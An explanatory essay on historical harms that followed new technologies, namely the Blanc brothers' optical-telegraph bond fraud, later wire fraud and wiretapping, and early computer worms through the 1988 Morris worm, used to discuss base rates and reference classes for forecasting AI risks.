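# How new technologies have created new kinds of harm, and what that implies for AI risks without precedent

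## What makes a kind of harm new, and why does a missing base rate matter?

New technologies sometimes bring crimes and accidents that could not have happened before, such as telegraph fraud, self-spreading computer programs and militant attacks with armed drones. Once such a harm has happened often enough, criminologists can study it and insurers can price it. It is harder to know what anyone can reasonably say about a harm before the first case. This is now a practical problem for artificial intelligence (AI), because many of the harms that people fear from AI have never occurred.

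House fires show how much a long record helps. In the United States in 2024, 1.39 million fires of all kinds killed 3,920 people and did $19.1 billion of damage, according to the National Fire Protection Association's *Fire Loss in the United States During 2024* (2026). In 2018, Americans had 363,000 home fires, about 1.1 for every thousand people, and lost $8.0 billion of property in them, according to association figures reported by the trade publication TheBigRedGuide. That is roughly $22,000 per fire, or $24.50 per person. An insurer that collected $24.50 from everyone, plus something for its own costs, could have covered all of those losses without knowing which houses would burn.

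In 1970, an insurer could not have calculated the expected loss from computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. No worm had yet done any damage, so there was no count of cases and no average loss to multiply it by. *Criminal Law in Cyberspace* (2001), a law review article, estimates that the ILoveYou worm caused more than $11 billion in losses thirty years later, and ranks it as possibly the most devastating crime in history in economic terms. A premium of zero would have been badly wrong. But in 1970 there were also no recorded losses from all the imaginable disasters that never happened, and an insurer that charged for every one of them would have priced its policies too high for anyone to buy.

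The insurer's 1.1 per thousand is a *base rate*, which is how often a type of event has happened in the past, per year or per opportunity. To calculate one, the insurer has to choose a *reference class*, the set of past cases to compare the new case with (all homes, say, or only timber ones in dry counties). The base rate can serve as a *prior*, the probability a person gives to something before considering the evidence at hand. An underwriter who starts from the rate for all homes and then sees frayed wiring raises their estimate of the fire risk. Base rates also become outdated. In 1980 there were 3.2 home fires per thousand people, so an insurer still using that figure in 2018 would have expected almost three times as many fires as there were.

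In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight sorted probabilities by how people come to know them. The probability of a roll of a fair die can be calculated, but the probability of a fire has to be worked out from records of past fires. Knight called a third kind "estimates", where there is no valid basis for grouping cases. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, who reaches some degree of confidence without a record of similar decisions to base it on. The risk of a computer worm in 1970 was also of this third kind.

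Knight called the difference one of degree, though, because nothing is absolutely unique and it is always possible to form a class "if the bars are let down". He also noted that a class can be formed from a forecaster's past judgments by counting how often they were right, which can provide a base rate for the forecaster even when the event has none.

A base rate can be missing because nobody was counting the harm, even though it was happening. Texas DPS's *NIBRS User Manual* (2017), the state's handbook for reporting offences to the FBI's crime statistics, had no entries for identity-related fraud, and no code for cyberspace as the place of an offence, until October 2017. Prosecutions can be an even worse guide to how often a harm occurs. Britain passed a law against computer misuse in 1990, but its prosecutors brought only about a hundred cases against hackers in the next ten years. In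 *Policing Cybercrimes* (2007), the criminologist David Wall contrasts that figure with the far higher numbers of incidents in some other statistics.

### What would remain without the technology

Wall also devised a test of how far a technology has transformed a crime, which is to imagine the technology gone and ask what is left of the offence. *What are Cybercrimes?* (2004/05) presents an early version as the "elimination test", which Wall later renamed the "transformation test". He had the Internet in mind, but the test works for other technologies too. It yields three grades of transformation, which Wall treats as points on a spectrum.

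An old crime committed with a new tool is at one end of the scale. Offenders use a computer to find out about a victim or to talk to each other, and without it they would go back to whatever they used before. An old crime that the technology has changed in scale or reach, such as fraud across borders, is further along. Without the Internet it would continue, but there would be less of it and it would cover a smaller area. At the far end are offences that would not exist without the Internet. Wall's preferred example is spam, which is illegal in its own right in many countries and also gives fraudsters a way to reach their victims. Brey (2017), in *Theorizing Technology and Its Role in Crime and Law Enforcement*, makes a similar distinction from the offender's side, between tools that make a crime possible and tools that make it more reliable, effective or safe.

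The far end of the spectrum suggests defining a *new category of harm* as a type of crime or accident that had no recorded cases before a given technology and would disappear without it. Car theft meets this definition, since it requires cars. Brey lists cars, with televisions and stereos, among the twentieth-century products that became prime targets of theft. Yet hardly anyone would call car theft a new kind of harm, because thieves had been taking horses for centuries. The definition can't separate new harms from old ones until someone settles how specifically to describe the offence.

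Wall's own examples shift for this reason. His early list of "true" cybercrimes included phishing, which is sending messages that appear to come from a bank to get a customer's details. The list in the later paper leaves phishing out, presumably because lying to people for money is not new. Anyone who describes spam as junk mail could leave it out too.

### The level of description

Criminal law mostly describes offences broadly. Susan Brenner, a law professor, points out in CircleID's *Crime vs. Cybercrime* (2005) that there is no separate crime of homicide by firearm or homicide by poison, because the law defines homicide by the death and the intention to cause it. The telephone gave swindlers new methods, but they were still committing fraud. Brenner likewise regards cybercrime as a "method crime" that traditional offences can cover with some revision.

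Wire fraud, which entered US federal law in 1952, was probably the first crime that a statute defined by the communications technology involved, according to the National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025). The FBI's list of offences in *Animal Cruelty and Cyber-Based Crimes in NIBRS* nonetheless groups wire fraud, identity theft and hacking with the confidence game under "Fraud Offenses". Someone looking for the past frequency of hacking can therefore find a long data series, a short one or none, depending on which category they use.

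Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The same event can belong to different classes, and its probability can depend on which class we use. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects both the frequency-based account of probability and its main rivals.

Narrowing the class does not solve the problem. Knight observed that if a group of men were alike in every respect, and in identical circumstances, they would all die at the same moment or all survive, which leaves no meaningful death rate. In practice, the cases run out long before a class becomes that uniform. A broad class contains many past cases that poorly resemble the new one, and narrowing it improves the resemblance but leaves few cases or none.

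Grouping a new harm into a broader category loses much more information in some cases than in others. Wire fraud is also fraud, so an investigator can learn from older frauds who lies, to whom and for what. A drone attack is also a bombing, and past bombings are good evidence of who wants to carry one out and what explosives do to a crowd, but much weaker evidence of how many groups can reach a target from the air.

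A self-copying program has no precedent as close as these. It can be classified as property damage, but the damage a vandal does doesn't keep spreading after the vandal leaves. Epidemics are more similar because they also spread by themselves, but criminal statistics don't cover them.

### Old wine in new bottles

Peter Grabosky argued in *Virtual Criminality* (2001) that computer crime was mostly old wine in new bottles. Computer criminals act out of greed, lust, revenge, or a desire for power or adventure, none of which is new. Online share fraud involves lying about what a share is worth or rigging the market in it. Adults who look for children in chat rooms once looked for them at bus stops and in schoolyards. Grabosky thought criminologists could explain all this with the three factors they already used for street crime: a motive, an opportunity and the absence of a capable guardian.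 He conceded that the efficiency of the technology might be without precedent, and that an offender could now do damage on the other side of the world as easily as next door.

*Criminal exploitation of new technologies*, a paper from the institute where Grabosky worked, goes further and counts "entirely new types of crime" among the results of technological change. Most replies to Grabosky accept that the crimes are old but argue that their scale is new. Majid Yar, in an essay reprinted in *Crime and Deviance in Cyberspace* (2017), applied the three-factor theory to online crime and found that its core concepts largely carried over. But the theory relies on offender and target being in the same place at the same time, which online crime does not require. One person with few resources can also reach thousands of people at once online. Yar concluded with "qualified support" for the idea that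 cybercrime is a distinctive form of crime.

Koops (2012), in *Criminal law and Cyberspace as a Challenge for Legal Research*, adds to the list of differences automation and losses that are negligible for each victim but add up to a large loss for society. He quotes Yvonne Jewkes and Yar's retort that, old or not, this is "an awful lot of wine". Miguel Cano Paños, who translated Grabosky's article into Spanish as *Criminalidad virtual* (2019), similarly argues that the wine may be the same, but a different bottle changes how one has to drink it.

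The two sides are partly answering different questions. Grabosky asks why people offend and whether criminology needs new theories to explain it, and he makes a good case there. A forecaster needs a frequency, and past frequencies depend on the distance and effort that crime involved at the time. In an invented example, a swindler who writes ten letters a day and fools one reader in a thousand finds a victim every hundred days. A program that sends a million messages a day and fools one reader in a hundred thousand finds ten victims a day. The program uses the same trick and succeeds a hundred times less often per message, but a forecaster who projected the old rate forward would underestimate the number of victims by a factor of a thousand, even if they understood swindlers correctly.

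An old crime at a new scale can therefore be almost as hard to forecast as one without precedent. But forecasters have more to work with in the case of the old crime, because if they guess that the number of attempts will rise sharply, they can keep what they know about motives and redo their estimates.

### Crimes and accidents

Brenner writes that in the Anglo-American legal tradition, a crime consists of conduct, intent and a forbidden result. Accidents lack the intent to harm, so their frequencies behave differently from those of crimes. Burglars adapt to alarms, which faulty wiring cannot do. Brey compares this adaptation to an arms race in which criminals build programs that enter computers in disguise, defenders respond with firewalls, and criminals then write programs that disable the firewalls.

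A base rate for accidents may therefore change slowly enough to stay useful, as the rate for home fires did over four decades. The rate for a deliberate harm can jump as soon as one offender finds a method that others can copy, and it can collapse when somebody blocks that method. Some harms are only partly deliberate, as when a person releases a program on purpose without intending the damage it causes.

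The history of crimes and accidents can show how long a harm took to follow a new technology. That time depends on which of two dates one counts from, and these can be far apart. The *invention date* is when the technology first worked. The *access date* is when the people who would misuse it could get it, or the people it would hurt could encounter it. The *lag* is the time from either date to the first recorded harm. Brey places the real breakthrough of computer crime in the 1990s, when the Internet became a mass medium. By then, computers had been in use for decades.

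Another question is who foresaw the harm, and how accurately. A fair tally of predictions has to include *false alarms*, which are predicted harms that did not happen even though nobody prevented them. A tally that leaves them out makes anyone who predicts enough disasters look accurate.

Hindsight makes the right reference class look obvious, so the hardest task is to establish what a careful person could have inferred from the cases available at the time. An underwriter who imagined a computer worm in 1970 could have compared it to vandalism, fraud or influenza, but would have had no loss records to help choose among them.

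## How did the telegraph give rise to fraud by wire?

The first telegraph network was optical and used no wires. According to History of Information's *The Optical Telegraph*, Claude Chappe sent his first message on 2 March 1791, to his brother, between two places in western France. By 1794 his line ran from Paris to Lille. *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855* (Field, 1994) counts more than 530 relay stations in France by the 1840s, along almost 5,000 kilometres of line.

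Each station stood on high ground or a tower, 8 to 10 kilometres from the next. It had three jointed arms on top, which an operator turned from below. The operator at the next station read the arms' position through a telescope and copied it. Two consecutive signals gave a page and a line in a codebook of 8,464 entries. Only senior officials had the codebook. The operators understood just a few service signals, including one that cancelled the previous signal.

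*Far Writer* (2016), a history of the telegraph, describes European rulers as treating it mainly as an instrument of state power and war. Chappe wanted to sell the service to merchants and bankers, but according to Field the French state accepted only his suggestion of sending out the national lottery results. The lottery was losing money because local speculators kept taking their own bets after official betting had closed and before the results arrived. Officials therefore knew, well before the 1830s, that people would exploit a delay in the news.

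### The Blanc brothers' scheme

The telegraph line from Paris reached Bordeaux in 1823. Traders at the Bordeaux exchange dealt in French government bonds, and news of the Paris market took several days to reach them by mail coach. Anyone who learned early that bonds had risen in Paris could buy them in Bordeaux from people who hadn't heard. As Standage recounts in *The crooked timber of humanity*, some traders used messengers and carrier pigeons to get the news early. The twins François and Joseph Blanc bribed a telegraph operator instead.

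The brothers' operator worked at Tours, about 200 kilometres from Paris and 300 from Bordeaux, so the news still had to get from Paris to Tours by road. Naked Security's *Forget VPNfilter*, a security firm's blog post that draws on the network historian Gerard Holzmann, explains that they needed someone at Tours because it was a junction. A director there decoded each message in full, corrected the errors and encoded it again. He would have removed any false signal from Paris, but one that started at Tours could travel all the way to Bordeaux.

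An accomplice in Paris watched the bond market and posted a parcel to Tours whenever the price moved by more than an agreed amount. The operator at Tours then slipped a wrong signal into a government message and followed it at once with the cancelling signal. The operators down the line copied both, as their instructions required. Outside Bordeaux, a former telegraph operator watched one of the last towers through a telescope, picked out the wrong signal and told the Blancs what it meant. At the end of the line, an official deleted the error and its correction, so the prefect received the message that Paris had sent.

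The operator could probably only have used a fake mistake. He had no codebook, so he couldn't have added a sensible word to a message, and a meaningless signal would have stood out in the decoded text unless someone cancelled it.

Naked Security estimates that a signal covered 10 kilometres about every 30 seconds. At that speed, it took about 15 minutes to get from Tours to Bordeaux. The brothers skipped three-fifths of the coach journey, which probably put them a day or more ahead of other traders.

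The best details of the payments come from a reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *1834* (2018), based on a January 1837 newspaper report of the indictment. Two employees at Tours each received 1,500 francs for joining, then 150 francs a month and 20 francs per message. Their normal wage was 1.50 francs a day, so the first payment equalled a thousand days' wages. The Paris accomplice sent 121 parcels of gloves, socks or neckties over two years, slightly more than one a week. The type of garment showed whether the price had gone up or down, and the colour showed by how much. Naked Security gives a simpler version, in which white wrapping paper meant a rise and grey meant a fall.

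The accounts agree that the scheme was exposed when an operator at Tours tried to pass the job on to someone else. He was ill according to Standage, taking leave according to Naked Security, and dying according to the reader's summary of the indictment. Operators were supposed to log every signal they sent, but apparently nobody spotted the pattern in the logs.

The date of the Bordeaux scandal is also less certain than popular versions suggest. Field puts it in 1834, while Hauber's *Komplott und Kommunikation*, a study of French telegraph policy, dates the first such cases to 1836. The scheme most likely began in 1834, the year Field gives, and was discovered in 1836. But it may have started slightly earlier, because the trial papers include a list of one operator's errors in 1833 and 1834.

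The Blancs stood trial in 1837 and went free, because no French law covered the misuse of a telegraph network. They had to pay a fine for the bribes, since bribery was already an offence. A charge of deceiving other traders would also have been difficult, because the brothers had told no lies about the market. The people who sold to them too cheaply knew less than they did.

In February 1814, a man in uniform arrived at Dover with false news that Napoleon was dead, and asked the navy to telegraph it to London. Fog stopped the signal, but the news travelled by road and bond prices jumped. A court convicted the hoax's organisers of conspiracy without needing any law about telegraphs.

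Standage calls the Blanc case the world's first cyber-attack. Whether it was also a new category of harm depends on how specifically we describe it. If we apply Wall's test and take the telegraph away, the brothers can still bribe officials and buy pigeons. They lose only the trick of hiding a signal in somebody else's message, which has no clear precedent in messages carried by road. But if we describe the case more broadly as trading on early news, there are plenty of older examples, and the Dover hoax shows that swindlers had already thought of using the telegraph twenty years earlier.

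### How long the harm took to arrive

For the Blanc scheme, there are three possible starting dates.

| Counting from | Years to the start of the scheme (1834) | Years to its discovery (1836) |
|---|---|---|
| Chappe's first test, 1791 (invention date) | 43 | 45 |
| First working line, Paris to Lille, 1794 | 40 | 42 |
| Line reaches Bordeaux, 1823 (access date) | 11 | 13 |

The lag is 43 years from the invention date but only 11 from the access date. The 11-year figure is more informative, because for most of those 43 years Bordeaux had no telegraph for anyone to misuse. Any comparison with other technologies must use the same starting point for each.

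Even 11 years is hard to interpret. The Blancs were born in December 1806, so they were 16 when the line opened. Someone older could have tried the same thing in 1824, and may have done so without getting caught. The brothers' own scheme was discovered only because an operator talked. The table gives the time to the first *recorded* case, which could be much later than the first case.

It is also debatable whether bond traders ever had "access" to a network that the law closed to them. But they could see the towers and reach the people who worked in them, which was enough to commit fraud.

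### Tapped wires and forged messages

Electric telegraphs worked at night and in fog, and companies opened them to anyone who could pay. The first English electric lines date to 1837, and France began switching from visual telegraphs in 1846, according to ETHW's engineering history page *France Builds Visual Telegraph*. According to Field, much of the early demand in the United States was for stock and commodity prices, shipping news and political news. He argues that the first trader to get a price gained far more from it than society did once everyone had it. That gap also made market news worth stealing.

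Stealing telegraphed information no longer required a bribed operator or a fake error, because a thief could attach a wire to the line and listen. The telegraph across the United States reached California in October 1861, and in 1862, before any known case of wiretapping, the state made it a crime to tap telegraph lines. Two years later, a court there convicted the first known offender, a stockbroker named D. C. Williams, who had listened in on companies' messages and sold the contents to stock traders. His conviction came about three years after the coast-to-coast line opened and 27 years after the first English lines.

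By the end of the century, American swindlers were making money by pretending to tap telegraph wires. In the confidence trick known as "the wire", a swindler told the victim that a friend in the telegraph office could hold back racing results for a few minutes, long enough to bet on a horse that had already won. The victim won a few small bets at a fake betting shop, then staked a large sum and lost it through a supposed misunderstanding, after which the shop disappeared. The trick could only work once real interception was familiar, because the victim had to believe that people stole racing news from the wires.

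Forged requests for money were a more direct threat to ordinary businesses. Ericsson's company history page, *The Telegraph, the Victorian Internet*, says banks were desperate for secure ways to send money. A clerk could compare the signature on a letter with earlier ones, but a telegram arrived in the receiving operator's handwriting, no matter who had sent it. Hauber describes the same difficulty with the optical telegraph. In 1816, the chief prosecutor at Lyon asked the justice minister, by telegraph, whether a telegraphed message was authentic enough to act on.

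The Minnesota Supreme Court ruled on a fraud by telegraph in 1888, in *McCord v. Western Union*. A telegraph operator had sent a Minneapolis firm a forged message asking for cash, in the name of a man it did business with. The firm sent the money by express delivery, and the operator, who was also the express company's local agent, took the package when it arrived. The court held the telegraph company liable. The crime was an ordinary theft by deception, but the operator had an advantage that few forgers of letters had, because he controlled the channel the victim relied on to know who was writing.

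Some telegraph frauds stayed hidden for much longer. After the British Post Office took over the country's telegraphs in 1870, customers paid for telegrams with stamps, usually a green one-shilling stamp. In 1872 and 1873, someone at the London Stock Exchange used forged stamps on telegraph forms and presumably kept the shillings. Nobody noticed for more than 25 years, so a list of telegraph frauds compiled in 1890 would have left this one out.

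### The law's response

France acted within a year of the discovery at Tours. On 6 January 1837, the interior minister, Adrien de Gasparin, proposed a state monopoly on telegraph lines. It came into force on 6 May, and anyone who sent signals without permission could then go to prison. According to Hauber, the telecommunications monopoly that grew out of this law lasted into the 1990s.

The United States had no federal law against fraud by wire until 1952, 108 years after Samuel Morse opened the telegraph line between Washington and Baltimore. The wire fraud statute makes it a crime to devise a scheme to defraud and use an interstate wire, radio or television transmission to carry it out. Congress had passed a similar law for the mail 80 years earlier, in 1872.

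During that long delay, states could still prosecute telegraph swindlers for fraud, theft or forgery, and federal prosecutors could use the mail fraud law whenever a scheme also involved a letter. Federal law did not cover schemes that used only the telegraph or telephone. When Congress closed that gap, its committees were mainly worried about swindlers on radio and television, and the telegraph was already in decline. The date of a statute is therefore a poor guide to when a harm began or how serious it was.

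The French law of 1837 and the Californian law of 1862 created telegraph offences long before the wire fraud statute, so the National Academies are also too broad in describing wire fraud as probably the first crime that a statute defined by its communications technology.

### What people had been afraid of

Most early fears about the telegraph were political. Field recounts that in September 1792 a Paris mob destroyed Chappe's apparatus, believing it was part of a plot to communicate with the imprisoned Louis XVI. After Napoleon's return from exile in 1815, some royalists accused telegraph officials of spreading false news on his behalf. Hauber links this to a wider royalist suspicion that fast communication could turn a local disturbance into a revolution.

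The same fear dominated the debate over the 1837 law. Gasparin told the deputies that recent uprisings had failed partly because the rebels had no long-distance communications of their own. He and the deputy who reported on the bill also mentioned speculators and private lines, but they kept returning to the danger of insurgents building telegraphs or seizing the state's. Rebel telegraph networks never appeared, but it is hard to call the fear a false alarm because the government's ban on private lines may have helped prevent them.

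People worried that the electric telegraph's wires would be easy to cut. In the 1840s, French defenders of the older optical telegraph towers argued that one man could cut a line in many places in a day without anyone stopping him. The army in Algeria kept using optical telegraphs and, according to Field, considered the lack of wires an advantage. The fear was well founded, at least in wartime, since both sides in the American Civil War cut telegraph lines and also tapped them.

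Fraud had a much smaller place in these early fears, even though the lottery had shown officials that people could profit from slow news. The idea of telegraph fraud reached a mass audience through Alexandre Dumas's novel *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which he began publishing in 1844, seven years after the Blancs' trial. In the novel, the Count bribes a telegraph operator to send false news from Spain, and a banker loses a fortune on Spanish bonds.

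## How did the computer worm go from fiction to a real outbreak?

A telegraph network carried only the messages that people sent, but a computer network can also carry programs that send themselves. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, helped settle the terms for them. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) defines a *worm* as a program that runs on its own and can pass a full working copy of itself to other machines. A *virus* is code that adds itself to another program and does nothing until somebody runs that program. A worm can therefore cross a network without anyone's help, but a virus usually needs a person to share a disk or open a file.

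Journalists and officials often ignored the difference between a worm and a virus. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors on the November 1988 outbreak, calls the program a virus "in deference to popular use", though it was a worm. A worm passes Wall's test more clearly than the Blanc brothers' scheme did, because a worm cannot exist without computers and a network.

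### Stories and early programs

Something very like a computer worm was described in print in May 1970, when the physicist Gregory Benford published the idea of a program called Virus, along with a program called Vaccine that people could buy to defeat it. According to Benford, whose account Spafford repeats in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, the idea came from his work at a laboratory in Livermore, California, where he and other scientists noticed that "bad code" could copy itself between their computers. The code eventually reached the Arpanet, the military-funded research network that grew into the Internet. Benford then wrote some programs of this kind on purpose, and they spread with surprising ease.

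If Benford's account is right, the fiction came from a laboratory accident. But he was recalling events from about 25 years earlier when he told the story in a 1994 letter to the *New York Times*.

The novelist David Gerrold, a friend of Benford's, used the idea in short stories that became *When Harlie Was One* (1972). In the novel, an unethical scientist writes a program named VIRUS. An infected computer dials phone numbers at random until it reaches another computer, then breaks in and leaves a copy. The copies slow each machine until it is useless for anything except infecting others. The scientist plans to sell a cure, but noise on a phone line changes VIRUS, so the cure stops working.

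The word "worm" comes from John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975). Its hero releases a "tapeworm" into a continental computer network, and nobody can kill it without destroying the network.

Programmers were already experimenting with real programs that moved between computers. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes Creeper, which an engineer named Thomas wrote in the early 1970s at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a firm that worked on the Arpanet. Creeper began to print a file, stopped, found another computer with the same operating system, moved there and started again. It ran on only one machine at a time. Thomas's colleague Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version that sometimes copied itself. A second program, Reaper, moved through the network to find copies of Creeper and shut them down.

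A guessing game called ANIMAL spread without any network. Its author, John Walker, worked with Univac mainframes and later recalled that other users kept asking him for copies. In 1975 he added a routine called PERVADE. Whenever someone played the game, PERVADE copied it into every directory the player had permission to change. People then carried it to other companies on tape. ANIMAL was closer to a virus than a worm because it copied itself only when someone played it. It did no deliberate damage.

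### The Xerox accident

John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, which had more than 100 computers on a local network. Most stood idle at night, running a memory test. Shoch and Hupp wanted to use them as one large machine, and borrowed Brunner's word for the programs that would do it.

Each Xerox worm consisted of segments running on several computers. To grow, a segment checked whether another computer was idle and, if so, had it restart and load a copy of the worm. The segments then exchanged messages, and when one stopped responding, the others looked for a replacement. No segment could take over a computer that was busy with something else. The worms also contained no code for writing to a disk, so that users could trust them. One worm displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, and another was an alarm clock that telephoned people.

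Early in the experiments, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight. By morning dozens of computers had crashed, some of them in locked rooms. When somebody restarted one, the worm loaded its program onto it and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines, so it could no longer start properly on a new computer and kept trying others.

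They had prepared for something like this because of what they call an "ill-formed but very real concern". They sent a special message over the network that stopped every segment of the worm, leaving 100 dead machines around the building. They later wrote a separate program to watch the network and shut down any worm that grew too large. After the initial test period, the worms ran without trouble, one of them for more than a month.

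The accident probably happened by 1980, because *Notes on the "Worm" programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1980) described the experiments in May of that year. The full report appeared in a leading computing journal in March 1982. Its readers could learn that a worm might multiply far beyond its author's plans and that it needed an off switch.

### Viruses in the 1980s

In 1983, a seminar got Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, thinking about programs that reproduce. He wrote a simple one and showed it to the class, and his adviser, Leonard Adleman, suggested calling it a virus. Cohen dated the first computer virus to 3 November 1983. He was the first to define the term formally, but others had already written such programs. According to Spafford, some existed on Apple II home computers by 1980, and one called Elk Cloner was circulating from 1981.

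Cohen went on to study how viruses spread and showed how quickly an infection could move between people who shared software (Orman, 2003, *The Morris Worm*). The models of the time therefore depended on how often users exchanged programs.

By 1987, viruses were a familiar problem on personal computers. GAO describes one found at Lehigh University that copied itself to four disks and then wrecked the file system of the machine it was on. Several hundred machines reportedly caught it, and in many cases everything stored on the disks was gone.

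In December 1987, a program called Christmas Tree spread through an international network of IBM mainframes. It showed the recipient a holiday message and mailed itself to other users, like a chain letter. According to GAO, it reportedly reached more than 130 countries, and some systems shut down. GAO considers the 1988 program the first large network outbreak because it was the first to spread over a network without help from users or other programs, though Christmas Tree could also count as the first.

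### The Morris worm

In October 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, began writing a program that would spread across the Internet. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, he wanted to show that security on computer networks was inadequate. Spafford is less sure. The program contained no instructions to damage anything, which fits a harmless purpose, but it also had no way to stop and was designed to hide. Fifteen years later, Morris had still not explained himself in public.

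The worm could enter two makes of computer that ran versions of Unix, the most common operating system on the Internet. It exploited flaws in two standard programs, guessed weak passwords, and used arrangements that let users move between computers without a password. On the evening of 2 November, Morris released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide that it came from Cornell.

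Morris wanted only one copy on each machine, since extra copies would slow the machine down and reveal the worm. Each new copy checked for another, and if it found one, one of the two was supposed to quit. But an administrator could have kept the worm out by faking the presence of a copy. To prevent this, Morris made one copy in seven keep running even if it found another.

That rule did harm because copies kept arriving at the same machines. Spafford's chronology includes one computer at the University of Chicago that logged more than 225 attempts in seven and a half hours, all from Cornell. If every attempt had succeeded, the rule would have left about 32 permanent copies there in that time. Morris had also counted on people restarting their computers every week or two, which would have cleared the copies. At the Chicago rate, a machine restarted once a week could have collected around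 700 copies between restarts.

Two other faults made things worse. A copy that was due to quit spent some time guessing passwords before quitting. On a heavily loaded machine, the check for other copies often failed, so more copies kept running and increased the load further.

The worm acted quickly. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* follows the main computer in his department at the University of Utah. The worm got in at 8:49 p.m. Pacific time. By 10:06 the computer was running as many programs as it could hold, and nobody could use it. A colleague killed all the copies of the worm at 10:20, but others arrived from outside, and he shut the machine down at 10:49.

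### Stopping it

Morris soon saw that the worm was out of control and contacted a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth. At 3:34 a.m. Eastern time, Sudduth posted an anonymous message explaining how to stop it. According to Seeley, the message got stuck at a computer that its operators had shut down to fight the worm, and arrived almost two days late.

Researchers at several universities worked out remedies. A group at Berkeley published first steps by 5 a.m. on Thursday, less than twelve hours after the release. That evening, people at Purdue found a simple way to block the worm. Berkeley also posted repairs for the flaws. By Friday evening most sites were clear. Many sites had cut themselves off from the network, which protected them but also kept the remedies from reaching them. A warning that Spafford sent at 8:18 on Thursday morning did not reach the University of Maryland until 9 p.m.

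*The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) credits the "old boy network" of Unix experts, who telephoned and emailed people they knew. The government played only a small part.

### How many machines did it reach?

Nobody counted. The Internet had about 60,000 computers at the time, and the published shares come from a few rough estimates.

| Machines infected | Share of 60,000 | Where the figure comes from |
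|---|---|---|
| About 6,000 | 1 in 10 | Press reports, which applied MIT's estimate for its own machines to the whole Internet |
| 1,000 to 3,000 | 1 in 60 to 1 in 20 | A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network |
| 3,000 to 6,000 | 1 in 20 to 1 in 10 | Spafford, citing "some estimates" of the spread |
| At least 3,000 | At least 1 in 20 | Orman, who gives no source for it |

The one-in-ten figure depends on MIT being typical, and GAO points out that other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. But the bottom of the Harvard range looks too low. Bradner's 1989 slides, *Worms, Viruses, etc*, report infections on "most" of Stanford's roughly 2,500 Unix computers, which would be more than 1,250 at one university. The total was probably a few thousand, with 6,000 towards the top of the plausible range.

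Estimates of the cost vary even more. The Harvard researcher put it between $100,000 and $10 million, and Bradner cites a trade newspaper's figure of $98 million for lost computer time. The $100,000 figure must be too low, because two government laboratories alone estimated their combined losses at $172,500. Almost all of that was staff time, since the worm destroyed no files. Experts told GAO that with a few changes, the program could have erased them.

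The first base rate for Internet worms would therefore have come from a single event, whose cost was uncertain by a factor of several hundred.

### The response team and the trial

The Pentagon's research agency, which had created the Arpanet, set up the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University within weeks. GAO dates it to mid-November, but Spafford says a separate break-in on 29 November prompted the decision, so the agency may have announced a plan first and acted on it later. The team had five staff and more than 100 specialists on call, but no power to make anyone follow its advice.

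Unlike the Blanc brothers, Morris faced an existing computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress had passed in 1986. It was unclear whether the act covered worms. In June 1989, GAO noted that nobody had tested it on such a case, and that merely slowing a computer might not count as preventing its use.

A jury convicted Morris in January 1990. He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal he argued that the government had to prove he meant to cause harm as well as to enter the computers. The statute punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby causes a loss of $1,000 or more. The judges compared it with the 1984 version, which had applied a mental requirement to both the access and the damage, while the new version applied one only to the access. They concluded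 that Morris was guilty even if the damage was an accident, and upheld the conviction.

### From idea to outbreak

The Morris worm came 16 years after Gerrold's novel, and the Xerox accident happened about halfway between them. These three events run in order from idea to laboratory accident to public outbreak, but other cases complicate that order. Creeper dates from around the time of Gerrold's stories, and Benford's account puts experiments before the fiction. ANIMAL spread to other companies years before the Xerox worm crashed any computers.

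The network's growth helps explain the last step, to a real outbreak. According to GAO, a network database listed about 200 computers in 1982, 20,000 in early 1987 and more than 60,000 two years later. A worm that reached one machine in ten in 1982 would have hit about 20, and their operators could have sorted it out by telephone.

The Morris worm came 19 years after the Arpanet started in 1969 (the invention date). The access date is harder to fix. Some students could use the Arpanet from early on, but the network reached most campuses only after the National Science Foundation began funding connections in the mid-1980s. Counting from 1986, when the foundation paid for a national backbone, the lag was about two years. One case can't show how long it usually takes to go from lab to outbreak, so it is little help in predicting when a successor to the AI-driven worm that researchers built in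 a lab in 2026 might cause one.

### Why the network's operators were unprepared

Ignorance was part of the reason. Seeley writes that there had been "plenty of speculation" about an attack on the Internet, but most administrators didn't know what a worm was. Many were researchers who looked after the computers part-time and had little reason to read science fiction or papers on distributed computing as warnings.

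People who knew about viruses often misjudged which computers were at risk. Orman recalls that Unix users saw infection as a hygiene problem among personal computer owners, who swapped games on disks. Unix users mostly wrote their own programs and seldom swapped disks, so they felt safe. Many also assumed that a computer that only exchanged email could not be infected. Cohen's results did not correct them, because his infection rates depended on people sharing software. The Morris worm spread without such sharing, and no one had measured how fast a program could travel by itself.

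Even the Xerox report could easily reassure readers. Its worms did useful work on machines set up to accept them, and the accident looked like a problem in managing such programs. The report didn't show that a worm could break into computers whose owners wanted to keep it out. Some people thought worms were harmless by definition, so they preferred to call Morris's program a virus.

Experts could be overconfident too. Bradner quotes 1983 testimony to Congress that dismissed the idea of technically gifted children outwitting the security specialists of big companies and the military as "utter nonsense". Bradner's slide names Robert T. Morris, but the speaker was presumably his father, also named Robert, who became chief scientist of the government's National Computer Security Center. The father also co-wrote a paper on Unix security that, according to Seeley, the son used in building the worm.

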